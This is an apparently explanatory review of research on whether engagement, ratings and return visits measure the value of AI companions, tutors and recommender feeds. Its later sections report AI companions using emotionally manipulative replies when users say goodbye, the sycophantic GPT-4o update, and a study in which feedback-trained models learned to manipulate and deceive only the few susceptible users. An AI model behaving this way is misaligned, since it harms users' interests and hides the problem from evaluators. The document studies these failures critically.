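Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure people take in an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave a cigarette and barely enjoy it. For an AI product, ratings are closer to liking and return visits are closer to wanting, so the two measures may not indicate the same kind of success. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking how likeable and engaging people found the AI. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, or how sad people felt that the week's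 conversations were over.

The table compares people who had the warmer settings with people who had the colder ones. All the ratings run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warmer minus colder settings |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful the AI was, whole month | +0.2 points, not significant |
| Separation distress | +6.0 points |
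| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10) |

The warmer AI lost most of its early advantage because people tired of it a little and came to like the colder one more. A company that compared the versions on the first day would have overestimated how much users would prefer the warm one a month later. People found the AI most appealing at a moderate warmth setting of +0.5, rather than at the warmest setting.

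Separation distress, by contrast, rose over the month, slightly faster with the warmer settings. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI for good. By then, they probably interpreted the question about sadness differently, so the rise may reflect the end of the study as much as growing attachment.

Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they call a signal of dependency forming. That figure can't be used as a count of people who were becoming dependent, because the combination was rarer than chance would produce. Wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%, so about 28% would show both if the two were unrelated. A more informative result is that for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more showed the pattern.

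The warmer settings improved people's mood straight after a conversation by 2.5 points on average, but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, they had produced no detectable gain in emotional health (wellbeing, depression and anxiety combined) or social health (loneliness and social ties). The trial was large enough to show that any gain in emotional health was probably smaller than about 0.05 SD.

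Participants were randomly assigned to an AI, so happier people could not have chosen the friendlier one. Everyone had the same schedule of conversations, so differences in time spent can't have hidden a benefit. In Prentice's terms, the treatment clearly changed the proxy (appeal) but did not detectably change the outcome (wellbeing). A company that chose the highest-rated version would have picked a moderately warm one, and its users would not have been detectably better off after a month.

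But fixing the schedule also removed one of the main ways a friendly AI might affect people. In ordinary life, they might talk to it for hours and lose sleep or time with friends. Because everyone in the trial used an AI, we also can't tell from the results whether a warm AI is better or worse than none.

The topic of conversation had a small effect. People who talked about their feelings found the AI more engaging at first than people who talked about policy, but a month later their emotional health was 0.06 SD lower than the policy group's. To see whether emotional conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had used the AI only once. Those who had discussed their feelings for a month were no worse off than this group, while those who had discussed policy seemed slightly better off. This suggests that people who discussed their feelings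 missed a benefit more than they were harmed. The evidence is tentative because the researchers did not randomise people between the two studies, and the published interval for the gain from policy talk (0.08 to 0.25 SD) fits poorly with the estimate of 0.09.

### Ratings from people who chose AI

Kirk's participants had to use whichever AI they received, whereas on the market the ratings come from people who wanted an AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested how much this choice matters. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute conversation with one or the other, so many people did not get their choice.

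The AI got higher ratings than the human stranger for empathy, enjoyment and satisfaction only among people who had asked for an AI. People who had wanted a human but got the AI rated it about the same as others rated a human, apart from slightly higher satisfaction. A language model scored the AI's messages as equally empathetic in both cases. High ratings for an AI companion may therefore partly reflect its users' preferences, and may not hold for someone whose school or doctor recommends it.

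Talking to the AI for five minutes made people more likely to say they would choose an AI next time, whatever they had wanted at first. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% said they would share a future emotional experience with an AI rather than a human stranger, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. People who had hoped for a human partner and were given one found that partner less supportive than they had expected.

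Shi and colleagues found a similar shift in Fang and colleagues' 981-person ChatGPT trial. Among people assigned to personal topics, the share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2% over four weeks, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. People could choose both. Preferences hardly changed among those assigned to practical topics.

Such a shift could increase return visits even if the AI did nothing for people's wellbeing. But these experiments recorded only what people said they would do, not whom they later turned to. The five-minute conversations were also with strangers, who may be a poor substitute for a close friend. Some of the shift may be harmless, if people have simply learned that an AI is more useful than they thought.

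### Two weeks without AI

If AI use replaces contact with other people, taking AI away should restore some of that contact. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested this with 625 American ChatGPT users in a deactivation study, a method researchers had earlier applied to social media. They randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked the main AI websites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages.

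About four in five of these people had used AI for social purposes, but most (84%) used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and only about 3% of their conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. The experiment therefore tests whether AI displaces human contact even when people use it mainly for things like recipes, shopping and work.

Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD compared with one day without it. The published p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.19 to −0.01, so the effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. People also reported more in-person contact (0.18 SD) and more support from others (0.10 SD). Their mood, general wellbeing and time spent working did not change significantly.

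Only 7.7% of participants mentioned asking relatives or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from ChatGPT, and 42% said their social lives had changed little or not at all. Zhao and colleagues found that people who were socialising more and enjoying it more after one week tended to be less lonely after two. That fits the idea of displacement, but the study didn't randomise how much people socialised, and someone who starts to feel less lonely for another reason may also go out more.

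Stopping AI use had the same effect on loneliness however much time people said they spent on AI each day, although heavy users should have gained the most if AI use makes people lonelier. The effect was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, so removing it changes more of their day. For example, someone who has asked ChatGPT for recipes since 2023 may have stopped phoning their mother for them, even if each question takes only a minute.

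That explanation is plausible but uncertain. People who opened accounts early may differ from later users in age, work or personality. The minutes were also self-reported, and errors in people's estimates would hide a real link. Self-reports and logs gave different results in this same study. Two weeks after the experiment, the people who had given up AI for longer said they were using it less than the others (by 0.43 SD). But among the 326 who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time.

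Participants also knew which group they were in, so anyone who believes that time away from technology is healthy may have reported feeling less lonely after two weeks without AI. Having the comparison group give up AI for one day reduced this problem, but a two-week break could still create a stronger expectation of benefit. However, a general expectation of feeling better should also have raised mood and wellbeing, which didn't improve. The two-week group also earned a larger bonus for staying off AI ($80, compared with $5.71 for one day), but extra money would be more likely to improve mood than to reduce loneliness.

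More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), probably in part because the bonus was much smaller. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for this difference. About a fifth of those who finished the two-week condition had used AI at some point during it, but the main estimate still counts them because it measures the effect of assignment. A bigger limitation is that everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, and people who depend on it for their job or for comfort might have refused.

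Two weeks after the experiment ended, the groups still differed in loneliness, by 0.16 SD, though only 442 people answered the follow-up survey. If the difference is real, a short break from AI may help people form lasting habits, such as asking a colleague first.

### Duration, comparison and outcome

| Trial | Length and use | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | One 15-minute chat | A human stranger, YouTube or nothing | Less lonely straight afterwards, about as much as with a stranger |
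| Therabot | About 6 hours over 8 weeks | Waiting list | Fewer symptoms |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 10 minutes a day for 21 days | Word games | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |
| Li and colleagues | 8 to 10 messages a day for 2 weeks | A human peer or a one-sentence journal | Chatbot no better than the journal, peer better than both |
| Kirk and colleagues | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday for 4 weeks | A colder version of the same AI | More appeal and attachment, no detectable gain in wellbeing |
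| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks without AI | 1 day without AI | 0.10 SD less lonely, no significant change in mood or general wellbeing |

The timing of the questions explains part of the pattern. In nearly every trial that asks people how they feel right after talking to a chatbot, they feel better. Li's students had a better mood after chatting with Sam but were no less lonely on day 15 than the students who kept a journal. Both results can be true of the same person, so the trials that found relief don't contradict those that found no lasting change.

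The comparison group matters at least as much. Chatbots did well against a waiting list or 15 minutes of doing nothing, but showed no clear advantage over doing a crossword or writing a single sentence in a diary. A waiting list may be the right comparison for someone who can't get a therapist, but Li's trial is a better guide for someone who would otherwise text a classmate.

Therabot also differs from the other chatbots because it was designed to treat particular symptoms, and its users were ill enough to have plenty of room for improvement. Most of Li's students were not very lonely, and Kirk's participants were a cross-section of British adults, so even a good companion might have had little to improve. We can't infer from Therabot that an ordinary companion treats depression, or from the companion trials that therapy chatbots don't work.

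The null results also don't rule out an effect as small as the one Zhao found. A trial with 155 people is too small to reliably detect a difference of 0.10 SD. A difference that size is modest for any one user, but it could matter if it applied to hundreds of millions of them.

None of these trials randomly assigned people to different amounts of companion use, so how the amount affects wellbeing remains unknown. Most also provided a chatbot for only a few minutes a day, to people who had not sought one out. To find out whether the heaviest users would be better off with less, researchers would have to repeat Zhao's experiment with people who spend hours a day with a companion, and arrange support for those who find it hard to stop.

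## What have recommender systems shown about engagement as a measure of value?

Companies that run search engines and social media feeds have studied engagement for far longer, and on far more people, than the makers of AI companions have. They can change what millions of randomly chosen users see and follow the effects for months or years. Most feeds depend on a recommender system, software that chooses which posts or videos to show each person.

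Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe how this works on one of China's largest short-video apps. When someone opens the app, the software narrows billions of videos down to several million candidates. For each one it predicts how long this user would watch and whether they would like or share it. In simplified form, the score is

score = a × predicted watch time + b × chance of a like + c × chance of a share

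where the company sets the weights a, b and c to suit its business goals. The 10 to 20 videos with the highest scores go to the user's phone. The average user receives about 400 videos a day and spends 1.8 hours in the app.

### The case for ranking by engagement

The usual defence of treating engagement as a measure of value is what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people show what they want by what they do. Someone who watches cooking videos every evening, and could stop at any moment, presumably prefers them to the alternatives. Viewers give up time to watch, whereas they give up nothing to answer a survey and may just choose the answer that sounds respectable.

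People return more often to feeds that rank by predicted engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with experts from seven large platforms and several universities. Several platforms had kept a random group of users on a mostly chronological feed, and those users spent less time and came back less often, even after months or years. In a 2020 experiment, a chronological feed cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The standard feeds in these comparisons also filter for quality, so the differences can't be attributed to engagement ranking alone.

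### A user with two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) question revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. They compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

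Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the judgement of the reflective self as what the user really wants. The user views items, such as videos, one after another. Four quantities determine what happens:

- **v** is the average value of an item while the reflective self is still interested.
- **W** is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do in the time an item takes.
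- **q**, the span, is the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- **p**, the moreishness, is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without deciding to.

While the reflective self is interested, the user views 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts of the session gives

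engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. If utility would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

Suppose an item is worth 2 and the alternative is worth 1. The table shows what happens when a platform changes its content in different ways.

| Content | Span (q) | Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Utility |
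|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Stays worthwhile for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions can grow from five items to eight because the content stays worthwhile for longer or because it becomes harder to put down. The user gains 3 units of utility in the first case and loses 3 in the second, but the platform's session data look the same. A platform that wanted only the user's good would still mistake the loss for a gain, because it can observe how long people stay but not what they get out of it. So would a well-meaning outsider whose browser plug-in re-ranked the feed using the same data.

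If a platform can change only moreishness and keeps every change that lengthens sessions, it ends up reducing the user's utility to zero. In the example, that happens at a moreishness of about 0.83, with sessions of ten items. If moreishness rises any further, the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

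Moreish videos are often more enjoyable too, so suppose that value rises with moreishness, as v = 2 + p. At a moreishness of 0.5, the user views six items and utility is 6.5, up from 5. At 0.8 the user views nine items and utility falls back to 5, and at 0.9 the user views 14 items and utility is only 0.5. A company that stopped testing at 0.5 would conclude that engagement and value rise together.

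Engagement can also rise while utility falls without any impulsive behavior, when content has a longer span but a lower value per item. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. In the model's terms, if one lesson is worth 10 and the time it takes is worth 1, the learner's net gain is 9. If the same material is spread over five lessons worth 2 each, each taking the same time as the original, the net gain falls to 5 and the learner has watched five times as much. The learner wants every lesson because the explanation isn't finished until the fifth.

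Engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item. Both conditions concern the content, so session lengths alone can't show whether they hold. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking a sample of users how satisfied they were and checking whether satisfaction was higher for longer sessions. A platform could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay, but it shouldn't aim only to minimise unwanted time, because that time is also zero for people who never visit.

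The model shows what can happen but not how often. It assumes that people know roughly what a visit will be worth to them, and that viewing one item doesn't change how much they enjoy later ones. It also treats the reflective self's judgment as correct by definition, but someone who watches football and thinks they ought to have been reading Tolstoy may still have been right to watch the football.

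### More searches from worse results

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an unplanned test of engagement as a measure of quality. A bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine Bing gave some users very poor search results. Those users made over 10% more distinct searches each, and revenue per user rose by over 30%. People had to search again to find what they needed, and the advertisements looked more useful next to bad results.

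Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the monthly number of searches into three parts:

searches = users × sessions per user × searches per session

A Bing user who has ten sessions a month, with two searches in each, would make 20 searches. If the results get worse and each session takes 2.2 searches, the total rises to 22. If the user later stops using Bing for some tasks and has only eight sessions, the total falls to 17.6. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend increasing sessions per user, on the assumption that satisfied people come back more. Fewer searches per session is also an improvement, but only if people are finding their answers, because the number also falls when they give up.

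A student who asks an AI tutor the same question three times because the first two explanations were confusing also raises the tutor's message count.

### What people say they want to see

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) used Twitter's feed to compare more directly what people click on with what they say they want. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten latest from accounts each user followed. Users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

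Across all tweets, users rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 SD higher than those in the chronological feed. Among political tweets, they rated its choices 0.18 SD lower. This experiment therefore doesn't prove that people dislike what engagement ranking gives them. But 0.06 SD is a small improvement for an algorithm with such a large effect on use. According to Cunningham and colleagues, users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

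Anger may explain the result for politics. Readers judged that 62% of the political tweets the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and people may well reply to a tweet they would rather not have seen. Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets by users' own answers. This reduced anger and hostility, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side, which is a drawback of giving people what they ask for.

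### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, reminders to take a break make a feed less moreish, so people leave sooner. The Chinese video app tried similar reminders in the spring of 2022, using short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers it was late and time to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the app raised the scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed.

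Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group assigned to the reminders, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. These are differences between the full groups, although only 18.5% of the users assigned to the reminders received one.

Luo and colleagues think the reminders helped the recommender system match videos to users' tastes. In their account, some users liked celebrity videos more than the system had predicted, so it began to show them more entertainment, and the better match kept them watching. But the changes in the feed seem small for such a large effect. Games gained the most, and their share of recommended videos rose only from about 3.9% to 4.1%. The random assignment is good evidence that the campaign increased use, but the explanation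 for the increase is less certain.

The campaign failed at its stated purpose, but by the logic of revealed preference it succeeded, because people received videos they preferred. The usage data are consistent with both conclusions, and the study didn't measure how people slept or whether they were glad they had stayed up.

### Paying people to leave

Deactivation studies measure wellbeing directly. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users $102 to give up the site for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. This freed an average of 60 minutes a day, some of which people spent with friends and family and some watching television alone. Their wellbeing improved by 0.09 SD, and about 80% said the break had been good for them. They also knew less about the news (by 0.19 SD). Several weeks after the experiment,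 they were using the Facebook app 22% less than the comparison group.

Yet before the experiment, the median user wanted $100 to leave Facebook for four weeks. After four weeks away, people lowered their price for another four weeks by up to 14%, which still left it high. These prices suggest that Facebook is worth a great deal to its users, even though most would report slightly higher wellbeing if they used it less. Allcott and colleagues don't settle which measure is right. Reported wellbeing leaves out other things people want, such as keeping up with relatives, and the prices people name are easy to manipulate.

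A much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election found smaller effects. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid a randomly chosen 27% to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest for one week, a design much like the one Zhao and colleagues later used for AI assistants. The longer deactivation improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

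The effects may have been this small partly because people mostly replaced one app with another. Phone records showed that people spent most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, on other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compares these platforms with other apps, not with time away from the phone. It also covers only people who were willing to stop using them for $25 a week, in the weeks before a tense election.

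Both experiments are also a reason to be cautious about surveys of AI companion users. In the 2018 study, correlations between Facebook use and wellbeing would have suggested a much larger harm than the experiment found. In the 2020 data, estimates based on correlations were wrong in unpredictable directions.

### Long-run use is a better guide than short-run use

In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to visit a platform, and the impulsive self can only prolong the visit. If that is roughly right, return visits should be better evidence of value than session length. Platforms have found results consistent with this when they rank partly by quality, using signals such as human raters' scores or clickbait detectors. Cunningham et al. and Sigerson et al. collect several cases in which the effect on use changed direction over time.

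| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube showed fewer "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality signals for a random group | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after a month | Lower activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
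| YouTube ranked by watch time as well as clicks | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |

A company that judged any of these changes by its early result would have made the wrong choice, even if it cared only about usage. Most companies run tests for a week or two, but Sigerson and colleagues report that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily visitors takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. The table includes only cases that became public, some through leaked documents, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

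Some kinds of early behaviour predict long-run use better than others. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) looked for signs that occasional users of Pinterest, a site for saving images and ideas, were about to become regular ones. Clicks were a bad sign once the analysis accounted for how much each person had been viewing, though they had seemed a good sign before that adjustment. Saving an item was a good sign either way. Cunningham and colleagues report that platform staff similarly find that actions requiring more effort or intent, such as a long comment or a bookmark, tend to matter more for retention.

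Platforms have also begun to ask users directly. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey of random viewers on how well a video matched their interests. When Meta's earlier rules identified a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. The company trained a model to predict the survey answers and added its predictions to the ranking. In a test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and retention improved. A system trained on the survey question should raise those ratings, so the retention result is more informative.

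In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, also at Meta, instead asked viewers how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The answers were better predictors of who came back the next day than likes, clicks or questions about whether the video had been worth the viewer's time. Using the answers in the ranking improved retention over a 14-day experiment.

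That question was chosen because it predicts whether people return, and people can return to things that do them no good. It may still be the best question for a business to ask. Another question tested, whether the video was worth the time, is closer to a question about value, but it predicted return less well.

None of this shows that retention is a valid proxy for wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large changes to ranking usually shift broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour "meaningful social interactions". It surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general wellbeing between those who had the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. If ranking barely affects wellbeing, there is little effect for any measure of use to predict. An average close to zero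 can also hide harm to a few people, as when diet videos reach someone with an eating disorder.

### From feeds to tutors and companions

Unlike feeds, tutors have a goal that can be tested. People open a feed for news, jokes and family photos, and no single test covers all of these, so platforms have some excuse for relying on engagement as a measure of value. A company with two versions of an AI tutor can randomly assign students to one or the other and give everyone the same unaided test a week later.

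Like recommender systems, tutors can hold users' attention for a long time while providing little value. A tutor that explains a step in six messages instead of two will have longer sessions, and the student may want every message. Retention is also a weaker guide for a tutor than for a search engine, because people always have more to look up, while a student who has mastered fractions has one less reason to come back. If the school requires the sessions, return visits don't show what the student prefers.

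For companions, return visits are more informative than minutes only if people think before deciding to return. Someone who opens the app at two in the morning because they feel awful, or because it sent a notification, may already be acting on impulse. The model also assumes that earlier items don't change how a person responds to later ones, which is doubtful for companions because people can grow attached to them.

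Companions also write their own content, whereas a feed can only choose among existing posts. A companion can compose a message for one person, adjust its warmth or end it with a question. A company that tuned a companion for longer conversations, or trained it on users' ratings, could therefore make it more moreish than a feed. On the other hand, the next video in a feed plays after a swipe, while a conversation continues only if the user thinks of something to say. That pause may give the reflective self more chances to stop, though none of these experiments tested this.

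## What happens when an AI tool is tuned to raise use or ratings?

Minutes of use, return visits and star ratings can be fair measures of whether an AI tool helps its users, but they can become poor ones once the company tries to raise them. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them to steer the economy.

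Suppose, with invented numbers, that useful replies add up to 10 minutes to a conversation with a chatbot, and hooks such as an unfinished story add up to 2. Longer conversations will then mostly be more useful ones. Now the company trains the chatbot to lengthen conversations. The chatbot starts ending every reply with a hook, which adds 8 minutes and is easier than making replies more useful. Conversations get longer but no more useful. Length and usefulness were correlated before this training, when nobody had shaped the replies to keep people talking.

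### Training a chatbot on its users' behaviour

Chai is a companion app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe an early and simple way of making such chatbots more engaging:

1. They labelled past replies by what the user did next, such as whether the user kept talking or pressed a button to get a different reply.
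2. They trained a small language model, called a reward model, to predict that label for any new reply.
3. For each message, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app showed the user the one with the highest predicted score.

They tried three reward models on new users for 30 days. The table compares each with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users retained at day 30 |
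|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Training on continued conversation lengthened chats the most and improved retention the least, so a company that judged the three methods by conversation length would have picked the one that kept the fewest users. In other tests, this training lengthened conversations by up to 70%. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports a similar pattern for Microsoft's earlier chatbot Zo. People who had very long sessions with Zo had fewer sessions, though that is only a correlation.

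Irvine and colleagues also trained reward models on star ratings. Of the replies users rated, 84% got the maximum four stars, which left the models little to learn from. Favouring replies likely to get four stars had no clear effect on conversation length, but favouring those likely to get at least three lengthened conversations by about 10%. Avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than seeking the best ones. The experiments did not measure whether users felt better or worse.

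Meta retrains the chatbot itself, whereas Chai's method only chose among drafts that the chatbot would have produced anyway. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, optimised "directly for product engagement metrics". Trained annotators compare replies and pick the more engaging one, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Other models predict whether a user will write back within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. Meta trains the chatbot on the highest-scoring drafts, then repeatedly adjusts it through reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely.

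Meta compared each new version with the previous one in a seven-day randomised test. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them. The second measure includes only people who used the characters at all, so it can fall when a version attracts many light users.

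Version 12 was the exception. People used it 2.9% less, even though the reward model scored its replies to real users' messages higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons. For successful versions, this win rate was between 50% and 65%. Training had produced replies that scored well with the reward model but did not engage people. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

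They could detect this failure because they measured both actual and predicted engagement. The new version would pass the same test if engagement rose while wellbeing fell.

Training an AI tool directly on wellbeing is much harder than training it on ratings. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call this a credit-assignment problem in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job may not know for a year whether the advice was good, and by then hundreds of other replies could also have affected the outcome. A thumbs-up arrives within seconds and applies to a single reply.

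Some replies that predict longer conversations are plainly undesirable. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of people whose chatbot use had become entangled with delusions. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest was over 50% longer. These messages may have kept people talking, or they may have been more common among people who were already absorbed. In either case, a reward model that learns what predicts a longer conversation would favour such replies.

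### Replies to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. The researchers had a language model play the user on six popular apps, exchange four messages and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or pretending to physically hold them back.

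On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies did. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31% and Character.AI at 26.5%. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none. These percentages cover only replies to goodbyes. In three sets of real chats that the researchers also examined, only 12% to 23% of conversations contained a goodbye, though goodbyes were more common in long conversations.

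The audit can't show that anyone trained the apps to respond this way. Users write many of the characters, and a model trained on a lot of fiction may produce dramatic farewells on its own. The researchers also tested whether training for longer sessions would reward such replies. They had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with one of six replies, chosen at random. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

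| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Asks whether the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 70 |

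All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline claim of up to 14 times more engagement applies only to the number of messages, which rose from 0.23 to 3.60 on average. Time spent rose at most about sixfold, and the largest increase was 82 seconds after a 15-minute chat.

People did not seem to stay because they were enjoying themselves. De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt when the reply arrived, and differences in enjoyment did not explain the extra time or messages. Curiosity explained part of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. This analysis is limited because the researchers randomised the replies but not the feelings.

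In a follow-up experiment, 1,160 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. Some were then told that it had one more thing to say, while others got a neutral goodbye. The first group expected to enjoy continuing no more than the second (57 and 58 out of 100), but they were much more curious (68 compared with 52).

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative farewell. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, often politely. The extra minutes are poor evidence of benefit, because these people had just said they wanted to stop. The farewell that kept people in the conversation longest also provoked no more intention to quit than the neutral one, so a company that tracked both session length and cancellations would probably keep using it.

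### The GPT-4o update

Training on ratings can go wrong in a similar way. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning too quick to flatter and agree with people. The updated model also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

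OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

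OpenAI's pre-release tests did not catch the model's sycophancy. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model appeared to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable user data more weight than the testers' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision. The user data was unlikely to reveal the problem, because the model had been trained partly to win users' approval.

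OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, so its account doesn't show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. Williams and Carroll isolated the effect of feedback by training models on ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The models reliably became manipulative or deceptive. When only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. If the same held for real users, only 20 people in a 1,000-person trial would encounter the problem, and they would give the model a thumbs-up.

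### Choosing the flatterer

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, tested whether people prefer flattery when they can compare it with alternatives. They had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of the same model. One affirmed the person's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which version they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance.

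People who chose the flattering chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were not significantly more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company that let users vote on its chatbot's style would therefore end up with the flattering style, for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the advice.

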